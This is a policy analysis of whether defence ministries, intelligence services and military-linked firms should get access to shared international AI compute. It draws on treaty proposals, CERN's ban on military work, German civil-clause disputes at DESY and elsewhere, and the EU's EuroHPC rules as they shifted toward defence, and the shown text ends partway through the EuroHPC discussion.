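# Military and Security-Agency Users of Shared International AI Compute: Admit or Exclude

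## Shared AI compute and who might use it

AI compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, which large companies install by the thousand in data centres. Researchers and some politicians have proposed that states pool part of it by jointly paying for a computing centre, or a group of centres, and sharing it under common access rules. The states would then have to decide whether defence ministries, intelligence services and state-owned firms with military ties may use the machines. No global facility of this kind exists, so the practical evidence has to come from institutions that faced a similar choice earlier, such as the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva and Europe's shared supercomputers. The proposals for a pooled facility mostly address other concerns, chiefly safety and economic competitiveness,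 and contain little about military and intelligence users.

### Why anyone would share

In a training run, a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers. The size of the run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) puts the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100, an Nvidia chip that policy papers use as a reference point, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 640 years to train GPT-4, so developers connect thousands of chips to train one model. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, also takes chips.

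Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. He expects the investment behind it to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which few owners can afford. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed 1.12 million more to China. The rest belong to smaller firms or to owners it could not identify.

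The numbers for a mid-sized country, or even a continent, are small by comparison. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, counted about 32,000 AI chips in the European Union's eight shared supercomputers. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. To help Europe catch up, the think tank proposed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each holding two AI chips, on no more than five campuses. It estimated the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for the GB200s.

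CERN's members jointly own particle accelerators that none of them would have built alone, and a "CERN for AI" would do the same with data centres. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, said that if such a body coordinated safety research, it would need its own data centres, high-performance computers and networks, as well as privileged access to commercial laboratories' models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up the CERN comparison in 2024. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a viewpoint by the computer scientist Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens, who want one European centre and complain that politicians risk diluting the idea.

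### A cap, and a share in return

So far the case for pooling is about money. That case changes if states also agree on a global compute cap, a limit on how much AI computing power states and firms may hold or use. No such cap is in force, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects AI much smarter than people to lead to human extinction, has drafted a detailed one.

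*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities. This cluster limit would slow secret violations of the training limit, since 16 H100s need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or four years at the 50 per cent utilisation that the paper assumes in its cost estimates.

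Under such a treaty, a state that owns few chips gives up the option of buying many later and will want something in return. Scher and colleagues mention "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as one inducement to join, and their first article denies non-members the right to own or run, without supervision, chips that could lead to superintelligence. Belfield's milder version of this incentive would let only states with a certified system of AI regulation import the most advanced chips. A pooled facility could serve as a guarantee of access by giving a government a measurable amount of compute, for instance a fixed number of chip-hours a year, on machines that another member cannot switch off at will.

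Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the one by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. The others rely on different mixes of inspections, registries, licences and controls built into the chips. Chips gathered in monitored facilities would not necessarily be shared, since a monitored data centre can still belong to one company or one army.

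### Who would ask, and for what

A military user is an armed force, a defence ministry, or a body working for either. Suppose a defence ministry wants to adapt an existing language model to its maintenance records to predict which spare parts its transport aircraft will need. It asks for 64 H100s for a fortnight. At half their peak speed, the chips would perform roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is tiny by commercial standards but within the range for which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval. The job involves no weapons, although the aircraft carry troops.

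Security agencies are the intelligence, policing, border and cyber-defence bodies outside the armed forces. A typical request might come from a national cyber-defence agency that wants several hundred chips for a year to run a model that searches the software of its country's power grid for flaws. Such work is dual use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and military ends. The agency would pass the flaws to the grid operators for repair, but an attacker could use the same list to break in. The distinction between military and security agencies is not always clear. America's National Security Agency intercepts communications and protects government networks, but it counts as a military user because it is part of the Pentagon.

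The proposals also need these agencies. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence services to find hidden chips. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests that the National Security Agency might regularly attack the shared project's defences to test them, but in the same passage he worries about the project falling under the control of "the national security state". A facility could easily end up depending on an agency for protection while refusing to run its computing jobs.

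A state-owned firm with military ties is probably the hardest applicant to classify. For example, a state-owned aircraft maker that sells both airliners and fighters could truthfully request compute to train a model that predicts airflow over an airliner's wing. Its engineers could later use the model, or just what they learned from building it, to design a fighter. Where governments deliberately mix civilian and military work, the firm's own managers may not know how the work will be used. The best-known case is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military research, industry and procurement, though *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) discusses it alongside an American effort to place military AI research centres in universities.

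### What the proposals contain on military users

One definition of a CERN for AI from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has states pooling infrastructure "for civilian rather than military purposes". But when he later asks what the plan for military uses is, he answers "I'm not sure" and calls this one of the hardest parts. He suggests that states could negotiate separate arms-control agreements for military AI below the frontier, with the shared project supplying technology to verify them. Or perhaps the project should admit only defensive military work, and even share the results worldwide so that nobody gains an advantage in attack.

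That last idea is less of a compromise than it looks, because someone would have to decide which projects are defensive. The cyber-defence request above shows why that is difficult, since finding a flaw takes the same computation whatever the finder plans to do with it. Brundage does not offer a test or claim to have one. He also expects states to join partly because the project would reduce the threat from their adversaries' military AI by making it a smaller share of the world's total. This works only if the shared project gets well ahead of what defence ministries run elsewhere.

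The Centre for Future Generations proposal by Juijn and colleagues divides the institution into two security tiers, using a scale from the American think tank RAND that runs from SL1 (stops amateurs) to SL5 (might stop the best-resourced state attackers). Open, shareable research sits at SL1 or SL2. Sensitive work sits at SL3 or SL4 and may include "defensive technology programs" such as automated cybersecurity, flagging disinformation and intelligence gathering. The plan therefore covers work of direct interest to an intelligence service. However, the tiers only determine how well work is protected, and the chapter on the institution's design has no rule on whether such a service could itself apply for machine time.

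The think tank's more detailed follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), also has no rule on defence ministries in its chapters on research, governance, membership and funding. It would keep sensitive research with dual-use potential in-house, with very little outside collaboration. Full member states would see this upper tier of research, but partial members would not. The institution could also turn away companies, even from full member states, if they have "concerning ties to non-trusted governments" or appear on European sanctions lists. Since the stated objections are to foreign ties and sanctions, an arms maker from a trusted country could presumably rent the spare capacity that the blueprint would sell to private companies. The omission is a little odd, because the blueprint takes its research model from ARPA, now DARPA, the Pentagon's own research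 agency.

Belfield's Chatham House essay does not discuss military users. It describes his preferred project, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, as more "peaceful" than the alternatives. In the abstract and introduction, those alternatives are projects run by big technology companies or by single nations. A project could be more peaceful than these and still do work for an army.

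Some papers from 2025 and 2026 do take positions on military AI, although on neighbouring questions:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, because inspectors there might see secrets that have nothing to do with AI.
- *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* calls for civil-military boundaries inside research institutions, and for treaties or norms that define when computing infrastructure becomes a military objective, meaning a lawful target in war. A host country might care about that definition more than about any access rule.
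- *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) wants participating states to monitor the compute that goes into military AI. Its case for limits on that compute depends on a hypothesis, still to be confirmed, that military risk rises with computing power more closely than risk from AI in general does.

The last of these would count military compute under a treaty but would not give a ministry any compute. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals into about three dozen categories, and none of these is a rule on military users either. The closest are customer checks by compute providers and licences for developers or users, each of which appears in two proposals. The comparison is about technical enforcement, so the absence of a rule on military users is weak evidence of what the proposals' drafters think.

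### Four ways to write the rule

An institution that wants to do better than this has four basic rules available, and it can combine them.

- A user rule admits or refuses applicants by who they are or who owns them. The provision on companies with ties to distrusted governments, from Petropoulos and colleagues, is one.
- A purpose rule admits or refuses work by what it is for, whoever does it, as in the clause of CERN's founding convention that rules out "work for military requirements".
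- A separation rule admits the civilian part of a mixed organisation if it is kept apart from the military part. CERN has worked with institutes that have a fence across the campus between the two, as the physicist John Ellis recounts in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025).
- A publication rule admits only work whose results will be made public. A facility could, for example, give the aircraft maker its chips on condition that it releases the finished airflow model to everyone.

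### What a refusal costs

Without a cap, a refused applicant can get chips elsewhere. At the 2025 prices in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the 64 H100s the defence ministry requested would cost about $2 million, a small purchase for almost any defence ministry, and it could rent them for less. The facility stays civilian, the ministry gets its spare-parts forecast, and neither has much reason to dispute the rule.

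Under a cap, the outcome for a refused ministry depends on how the treaty treats national holdings. If states may keep their own clusters in monitored facilities, the ministry can run its job at home, with inspectors in the building. Many ministries would dislike that for the reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about military sites. If the pooled facility is the only lawful place for large clusters, the ministry can run only what fits on 16 H100s. The drafters could also include a military exemption, a provision that leaves military holdings or activities outside the limits or the inspections, as some arms-control treaties have done. The ministry would then hardly need the pooled facility, and the other members would have to accept military clusters that nobody counts.

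If a defence ministry expects to lose access to large-scale AI, it has a strong reason to argue against joining before its government signs. That argument would carry weight in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement Scher and colleagues treat as indispensable. Staying out is harder for a state with no part in the chip supply chain, because it could be left without chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines.

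Admitting the ministry would mean that its neighbours help pay for machines that serve its army, and some of them might regard that army as the main threat they face. They could respond by asking for the same access for their own forces, demanding to see what the ministry runs, or staying out.

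## CERN: no work for military requirements

Several proposals for pooled AI compute take CERN as their model, and CERN has had a rule on military work from the start. Under Article II of its founding convention of 1 July 1953, the Organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The French text says that it "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires" (refrains from any activity for military purposes). In both languages, the same sentence also requires CERN's results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), from the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad*, prints the two equally authoritative texts side by side.

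The English and French wordings are close, but a lawyer could distinguish them. The English "military requirements" suggests needs that an armed force has stated, such as an order for a better radar component. The French refers to military purposes, which can exist without an order, for example when a physicist develops a detector in the hope of selling it to a navy. On this reading, the French covers more kinds of work. The English verb is broader, though, because having "no concern" with military work seems to rule out helping a partner with it, whereas an organisation could refrain from military activity of its own and still give that help. John Ellis, in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, thinks the French is perhaps the clearer of the two. Neither text defines "military". If member states disagree about the meaning and the CERN Council cannot settle it,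 the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice, unless the states choose another method.

Ellis traces the clause to the Second World War. CERN's founders wanted to bring together scientists from European countries that had just fought each other, and a laboratory that did weapons work for one of them would have been useless for that. Secrecy also mattered, at least to Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the organising. The blogger Seifert recounts that Amaldi gave up fission research in 1942 to stay out of the war effort. In 1946 Amaldi turned down a Chicago professorship because the secrecy around Enrico Fermi's work there shocked him. Seifert also believes that the United States backed the laboratory partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, since a centre without reactors would occupy physicists who might otherwise build bombs. He calls his essay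 "~propaganda" and a patchwork of inferences, so his claim about the American motive needs better support. The convention is at least consistent with that claim, since the original programme lists two accelerators, cosmic-ray research and theory, but no reactor.

Article II regulates what CERN works on. Neither it nor the articles on membership and staff mention soldiers, defence ministries or arms companies. Existing members admit a new state by unanimous vote, and visiting scientists come under the Director-General's authority, whoever employs them at home. CERN has even taken material from a navy. Physicists building CMS, one of its large detectors, needed high-quality brass, and Russian colleagues remembered that the navy had used such brass for shell casings in the 1940s. Jung (2025), a physicist who campaigns for civilian-only research, recounts that the Russian naval command quickly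 agreed to release the casings, which were melted down in Belarus and used in the detector.

The rule is also very hard to change, because any amendment to the convention needs written acceptance from every member state. The members rewrote large parts of the convention with effect from 1971, but the current text of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) still has the English sentence word for word.

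### Refusals and fences

Article II, read literally, would let CERN do pure particle physics with a weapons laboratory, but CERN is stricter in practice. Ellis describes two refusals without giving names. In one, he and a Director-General visited a research group abroad to discuss working together, but the meeting soon ended because the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. In the other, an institute approached CERN, and discussions ended when CERN's background check found work on ballistic missiles.

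The partners' military work does not seem to have been part of the proposed collaboration in either story. CERN turned them down because of that other work, so a rule about purposes worked much like a rule about users.

Mixed civilian-military institutes, inside and outside the member states, can get around this by putting a fence across the campus, because CERN will work with the staff on the civilian side. A fence is crude, but an outsider can check that it exists without seeing any secrets. It cannot stop a physicist from later moving to the military side and taking the knowledge along.

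CERN's rule against military work is harder to enforce on individual researchers. About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries carry out most of CERN's experiments. CERN treats those working on site as personnel and expects them to follow its Code of Conduct, including its peaceful mission, but Ellis admits that it is difficult to monitor whether they all do. National funders handle some of the enforcement, such as Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council, which has to make sure that the scientists it funds respect the convention.

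Nearly all of this depends on one physicist's memory, in a paper that argues for civilian-only research. Ellis says that, "to my knowledge", CERN has always applied the rule strictly, but he gives no figures for how many partners it has checked, refused or missed. His stories are good evidence that CERN asks about military work and that the answer can end a negotiation, but much weaker evidence that little military work gets past its checks.

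### From the convention into contracts

CERN's member states accept Article II by joining, and CERN writes the rule into its contracts with everyone else. Non-member countries sign cooperation agreements under which their scientists may use the results only for non-military purposes. Similar wording appears in the memoranda for individual experiments and for the Future Circular Collider, a larger machine that CERN is studying.

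The rule applies to companies that license CERN's technology. In 2016 CERN's scientists and engineers brought 91 new technologies, from early ideas to working systems, to the group that handles such deals. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that its contracts prohibit military applications. In its policy on spin-off companies, CERN (2018) lists "No technology transfer for military applications" among ten general principles. The rule restricts how the technology is used, so a company that makes both airliners and fighter jets could apparently license a CERN sensor for its airliners.

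The same company could not sponsor a CERN exhibition. In its ethical policy on fundraising, CERN (2022) undertakes never to raise money from tobacco companies, or from supporters whose main activities relate to the weapons, armaments or other military industry or who receive significant income from it. This is a user rule, and it suits donations because a gift to an exhibition has no military or civilian purpose to examine, so CERN can judge little besides the donor's identity. The policy does not cover contributions of more than 750,000 Swiss francs a year from non-member governments, nearly all of which have armies. The Council decides on those contributions.

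Because CERN has a duty to publish, its licensing rule prevents much less military use than it appears to. Suppose a CERN group designs a chip that keeps working under heavy radiation. If CERN licenses the design to a company, the contract can forbid its use in missiles, and CERN can enforce those terms. If the group publishes the full design, a missile maker can download it without signing anything. CERN acknowledges this limit in its explanation of its contracts, which says that a contract can prohibit military use of a technology but publishing it cannot.

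CERN has also been making more of its work available without restrictions on use. Ellis reports that it insists on open-access publication and has extended the principle to software, hardware and infrastructure. Under the 2018 policy, a company may need no dedicated licence for open-source technology. Standard open-source licences permit any use, including military use. The policy puts spreading a technology ahead of earning money from it when the two conflict, but sets no priority between spreading a technology and keeping it from armies.

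On the other hand, the duty to publish keeps some military users away. Ellis thinks it is a significant obstacle to working with institutes that do military or dual-use research, since they usually need secrecy. If an army did accept publication, its rivals could read the same material. But the duty covers only CERN's results. Under the convention, a member state may withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security. A government can therefore read everything CERN publishes and keep secret what it builds from it.

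### Shutting out a country

At the end of 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, and the agreements expired during 2024. According to Jung, about 800 scientists had to leave. The decision excluded institutes based on their country, whether or not they did any military work.

CERN kept its link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, Russia, though under restrictions. JINR is an international organisation whose charter commits it to peaceful purposes. Its physicists could therefore stay in CERN projects that were closed to physicists at Russian national institutes.

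Before its decision on Russia, CERN had excluded a country only once, when it shut out Serbia and Montenegro in 1993 to comply with a mandatory decision of the UN Security Council. It had no such mandate for excluding Russia, and it had worked with Soviet physicists through most of the Cold War.

A state considering whether to help pay for a pooled facility would have to think about both kinds of exclusion, because it could obey a ban on military work and still lose access if other members objected to its foreign policy. Jung makes this argument about physics, asking which country will want to help pay for future projects if it might later be excluded. A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying in advance the grounds for suspension and what happens to a suspended member's contributions.

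Some institutions combine the two tests. The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has had a charter on partnerships since December 2024. The university reportedly stops collaborations that both have dual-use potential and involve partners in countries it considers problematic for human rights or international law. In 2025 it listed Iran, Israel and Russia.

### The argument over DESY

The most detailed recent argument about civilian-only laboratories took place at DESY, Germany's national accelerator centre in Hamburg. It concerned a civil clause, the German term for a commitment to do research only for civil and peaceful purposes. The occupying powers introduced the first one at the Technical University of Berlin in 1946 because the university had contributed to V2 rocket research. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have one. Most adopted it voluntarily,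 though the trade union ver.di's *Thesenpapier Militarisierung der Forschung* points out that Bremen and Thuringia have written civil clauses into state law.

DESY's guiding principles, *Mission und Leitbild*, commit its research to "zivilen und friedlichen Zwecken" (civil and peaceful purposes). The English version, *Mission and guiding principles*, is vaguer, with goals that are "peaceful and serve civil society". In June 2024 the directorate told a staff meeting that it wanted to discuss whether a strict separation from military research was still appropriate. According to Jung, who cites the magazine *Der Spiegel*, it wanted to delete the word "zivil". The clause would then require only peaceful purposes, and most defence ministries would describe their own work as keeping the peace.

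Opponents on the staff started a petition, and Jung (2024), in *Opening DESY for military research*, took the matter to a discussion at the laboratory that July. The DESY physicist Alexander Glazov later set out the case for staying civilian in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*:

- Large machines depend on foreign money, and partners will stop contributing to a laboratory that does military research. Russia paid about 27 per cent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates.
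- DESY publishes its results and lets researchers from all over the world use its facilities. Military research needs secrecy and restricted access.
- Many physicists chose DESY because its work was not military. They would have to accept work that they object to or leave a place where they have spent much of their careers.
- Military research would attract hackers and spies, and in a war an enemy could consider the laboratory a legitimate target. DESY is in the middle of Hamburg. Glazov even worries that attackers might go after employees for the devices they use to log in to its computers.

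The XFEL is an awkward example for the first of these. The war put Russia's investment in doubt while DESY was still civilian, so a civil clause is clearly not enough to protect a partnership, though it may still help. Ellis believes that avoiding any military association was key to CERN's growth into a global centre, with teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and the United States. That is reasonable, but CERN also had accelerators that these countries could not find elsewhere, and there is no CERN that did military work to compare it with.

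The argument from staff consent is strong at an old laboratory but weaker at a new one, which could tell recruits about its military users before they sign. The argument about targets would apply fully to a pooled facility, particularly one that held much of its members' AI capacity. Glazov suggests putting any additional military research in dedicated facilities in less populated areas, with their own security. Ellis thinks CERN could perhaps keep working with DESY if DESY kept such research separate, though he fears this would change the institute for the worse.

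German government and expert bodies, by contrast, have argued for loosening the separation between civilian and military research. In March 2024 the federal research ministry called for closer cooperation between the two, with funding incentives to encourage it. The European Commission was also pressing for more dual-use research. The German government's expert commission on research and innovation recommended ending the strict separation where appropriate, so that each side could benefit from the other's discoveries. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and named AI among the technologies it wants to promote for the armed forces.

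In *Innovation durch Sicherheit, Innovation für Sicherheit* (2026), Stifterverband, an association that promotes German research, describes security-relevant research as a core part of the civil innovation system. It warns that security and economic gains will fall short unless defence spending becomes more innovative. The engineering academy acatech finds that Germany has barely made systematic use of what its research system could contribute to security. It wants to change this without giving up academic freedom, international cooperation or open innovation. In 2022, acatech cautioned that Germany's reputation as a peaceful nation could suffer if the country became too assertive about military spending.

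A joint committee of the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, has also warned that some civil clauses may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. The consent argument also counts against such clauses when a physicist wants to work on air defence for reasons of conscience.

These arguments mostly concern what a country, or an alliance of like-minded countries, loses by keeping its best laboratories away from its own forces. They apply poorly to a shared facility whose members include rivals, because a spillover to one member's army could threaten another member. They are stronger for DESY, where German taxpayers provide most of the funding and the army that might benefit is their own.

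DESY does not appear to have announced a decision. Beate Heinemann became head of the laboratory on 1 April 2025 (DESY, 2025), and later that year Jung still described the proposal as pending and contested. A copy of the guiding principles on DESY's website in August 2026 had the old wording, although it may belong to an older version of the site.

The existing clause has not kept arms companies out of DESY's projects. DESY is working with Israel's Weizmann Institute on ULTRASAT, an astronomy satellite with a wide-angle camera. Jung objects that the arms makers Elbit Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries are involved. He cites a former DESY project leader who suspects that Elbit could adapt the camera technology for reconnaissance satellites. There is no evidence that Elbit has done so. But a clause based on the purpose of the research would allow a project like this, because its purpose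 is astronomy.

Other German institutions have moved faster than DESY:

- Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that forbids civil clauses at its universities. Stemmler (2026), in *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, reports that the state's constitutional court upheld the ban but did not let the state force universities to cooperate with the army.
- The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which has a civil clause, published a position paper on security-related research in April 2026. The discussions behind it covered drones and drone defence, according to KIT (2026). KIT's *Security-relevant Research* rules out work on concrete weapon systems, and adds that an open university lacks the secrecy arrangements for it anyway.
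- The University of Kassel's clause committed it exclusively to peaceful goals, as the campaign page Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* sets out. A week after the date set for a senate vote in November 2026, the World Socialist Web Site's *German university calls in police to suppress protests* (2026), a strongly partisan source, reported that the university had abolished it and that police had cleared a protest from a lecture hall.
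- In Bremen, two opposition parties want to abolish the clause in state law, and so does the Green senator who originally proposed it, according to Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*.

A university senate or a state parliament can rewrite a civil clause within months when the political mood changes. CERN's clause has outlasted several such changes, probably in large part because changing it requires every member's consent. Founders of a pooled facility who want a civilian rule to last should put it in the treaty rather than a mission statement.

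The two German camps are closer on practical arrangements than on principle. The German Rectors' Conference (HRK) resolution *Zur sicherheitsrelevanten Forschung und Entwicklung an Hochschulen* (in English, *On security-related research and development at universities*), adopted in April 2026, suggests shared hubs where researchers can choose to do security and defence work under heightened security. Glazov's dedicated facilities would be similar. For AI compute, the equivalent is a separate military cluster with its own staff and budget, which the pooled facility neither runs nor pays for.

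### Why the clause is cheap for physicists

CERN has probably given up very little by refusing military work. High-energy proton collisions have few military uses, and CERN's programme never included the reactors that might have interested armies. A defence ministry can continue its work without CERN, but it might not be able to if it were refused AI compute under a global cap.

CERN's exclusion is also easier to apply because an accelerator is a specialised machine. Nobody can design a fighter aircraft with a proton beam, so CERN can judge most proposals by their physics. The operator of a pooled AI computing facility would have to trust the applicant's description or examine the code and data, and even then might not be able to tell an airliner's wing from a fighter's.

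CERN's separation of civilian and military work would also be harder to copy at a shared computing centre, because users log in from elsewhere, whereas CERN's partners do much of their work at laboratories that a visitor can walk around. An aircraft maker would have to divide its networks, data and engineers so that nothing from the civilian account reached its fighter team. The facility could require this, but checking it would take something closer to an audit than a site visit.

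The biggest difference between CERN and a shared AI facility may be how much each can publish. CERN can publish nearly everything because a paper on the Higgs boson gives an army no obvious advantage. A facility that trained powerful AI models and released them would give every army a working tool. The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore keep sensitive research in-house, and a good deal of safety research probably needs such protection. But a facility that allows secret work loses the screening effect that Ellis values, because an intelligence service no longer has to choose between secrecy and access. So a CERN for AI could not simply adopt both the ban on military work and the publication requirement in Article II.

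CERN's narrow programme would be the easiest part of its design to transfer. The convention confines CERN to a list of activities in particle physics, and a new programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states. A pooled facility could run only listed programmes, such as climate modelling, medical research and safety testing. The aircraft maker's airflow model would then fall outside the list, and nobody would need to decide whether it was military. But a short list would also exclude a lot of harmless civilian work, and states that had given up the right to build their own large clusters would be unlikely to accept such limited access as fair compensation.

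## Europe's shared supercomputers: from civil use only to defence

The nearest thing to a pooled facility today is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European states and shares out time on them. When EuroHPC began in 2018, its rules strictly limited the machines to civilian use. The EU loosened this restriction in 2021 and removed it in January 2026, in the same law that authorised a new class of machine big enough to train advanced AI models.

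### Who pays, and who gets the time

*Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018) set up EuroHPC, and *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) replaced that regulation. EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states (EU countries and some associated non-EU countries) and private industry associations.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the Union's maximum contribution to EuroHPC to €4.12 billion, which the participating states must at least match. About €2.14 billion comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for the machines, and €1.66 billion from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The remaining €320 million comes from the Connecting Europe Facility, a fund for transport, energy and digital networks. Each programme has its own rules on military work, so what EuroHPC may support depends partly on which programme the money comes from.

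Each funder's share of computing time depends on how much it pays. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running the most powerful supercomputers, and gets up to half of their time in return. For mid-range machines the limit is 35 per cent. The host country, or the group of countries that share the hosting, gets the remaining time.

Researchers and companies normally apply for the Union's share through open calls, and other experts review their proposals. Public users and small companies working on their own innovations pay nothing. Companies that want time for commercial work pay market prices, and together they may use no more than 20 per cent of the Union's share, which is at most 7 per cent of a mid-range machine's total. EuroHPC also requires users to publish what they learn, except for small companies' private innovation.

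Some of these supercomputers are now "AI factories", which have many AI chips and staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, with roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents. The planned AI gigafactories would be at least three to four times that size and built mostly with private money. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed would take about six hours to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

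### The civilian rule before 2026

The phrase "exclusive focus on civil applications" comes from EuroHPC's first set of rules. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, uses it in its summary of the 2018 law. According to that summary, the rule covered the Union's share of computing time but not the host countries' share.

Under Article 16(1) of the 2021 law, the use of EuroHPC supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". The law extended the rule to the whole machine, including the host's share, but dropped the word "exclusive". Read literally, the new requirement is still met if a navy uses a tenth of a supercomputer's time and climate and drug research take up the rest.

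The same law offered defence and security agencies two more possible routes to access. Its Recital 50 counts cybersecurity applications "that may be of dual use" as civilian, so a cyber-defence agency that wanted to search power-grid software for flaws would have had a decent case for access. Article 17(9) goes further by requiring EuroHPC's executive director to grant direct access, at the Union's request, in cases the Union considers essential for its security and defence. This provision, which is still in force, also covers health and climate emergencies and lets the Union skip the usual competition for computing time.

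From 2021 the law gave defence work a route to the shared supercomputers, but only at the Union's request. An arms company or defence ministry that applied in the ordinary way was still subject to the civilian focus and the rules of the individual site.

### How Vega and Discoverer apply it

Vega, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Slovenia, still has the older and stricter wording. HPC Vega's *General Terms of Use* require an exclusive focus on civil applications from anyone who opens an account. The terms do not define "civil", but they give the operators several ways to enforce it:

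- The user and the operator agree on a purpose before the account opens, and the user may not depart from it.
- Administrators may look at a user's software and data and monitor network traffic.
- They can close an account without notice if they have a justified suspicion that the user is breaking the terms.
- Users must release research results publicly unless they have agreed otherwise, for instance in a commercial contract.

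Discoverer, in Sofia, has a much more detailed rule. Its operator, the consortium PetaSC, published a new policy on 8 June 2026, almost five months after the EU deleted the civilian focus from EuroHPC's law. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) bans the design, development or analysis of weapons and military systems, and of dual-use applications "intended for military end-use". The ban covers every type of access, including time that EuroHPC or Bulgaria allocates.

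The rule restricts what the machine is used for, so a company that makes both tractors and tank parts can apply to use it for tractors. Commercial users must certify that their work is civilian before they get an account, and PetaSC may audit their use. If they break the rules, PetaSC can cancel their jobs, suspend or revoke their access, and count the breach against later applications.

The policy bars users from applying a project's results to military purposes after the project ends, unless the law and PetaSC explicitly authorise it in writing. Users should not expect this authorisation under standard access. The ban on running weapons work on the machine has no such exception. But a project contract takes precedence over the policy if the two conflict, so PetaSC could presumably sign a contract with different terms.

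Enforcement depends heavily on users' honesty. PetaSC has better tools for detecting cryptocurrency mining than for detecting that a project has a military customer. It does not routinely inspect the contents of users' datasets, although it can if it has a substantiated security concern. Even a full inspection would often reveal little about a project's purpose, since the same pictures of fields and roads can train a crop-survey drone or an artillery spotter.

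A site probably cannot stay civilian in every case if EuroHPC wants to run a defence project on it. Hosts have to provide access on the conditions that EuroHPC's Governing Board sets for the Union's share, and Discoverer's own policy gives way to mandatory law. A host would have a weak basis for refusing a Union request under Article 17(9). For ordinary applications, the local ban still seems to apply. A user's employer may also have a stricter rule than the site, as at German universities with civil clauses.

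### December 2025: money for defence

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which explain why the legislators acted, followed by articles, which are legally binding. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital alone gives nobody a right to supercomputer time. This matters because the boldest language about AI and defence is all in recitals.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* of 19 December 2025 changed five laws to direct more of the EU budget towards defence. According to Recital 4, gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies. Recital 14 lists the defence industry among the sectors that AI factories and gigafactories are meant to make more competitive.

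The articles are more modest. They make these changes to the Digital Europe Programme, which buys EuroHPC's machines:

- The programme gets a new objective, to support and accelerate dual-use projects.
- It may pay for deploying and operating AI factories and gigafactories. The article on this does not mention defence.
- Defence joins health, education, transport and others on a list of areas that the programme helps to "deploy and access" technologies such as supercomputing and AI.
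- For dual-use projects, the programme may exclude companies that are controlled from outside the EU. It may extend that exclusion to the use of the computing capacity it pays for.

The third change comes closest to a rule on access. It lets the EU pay to help a defence ministry use a supercomputer, but does not oblige any computing centre to admit the ministry.

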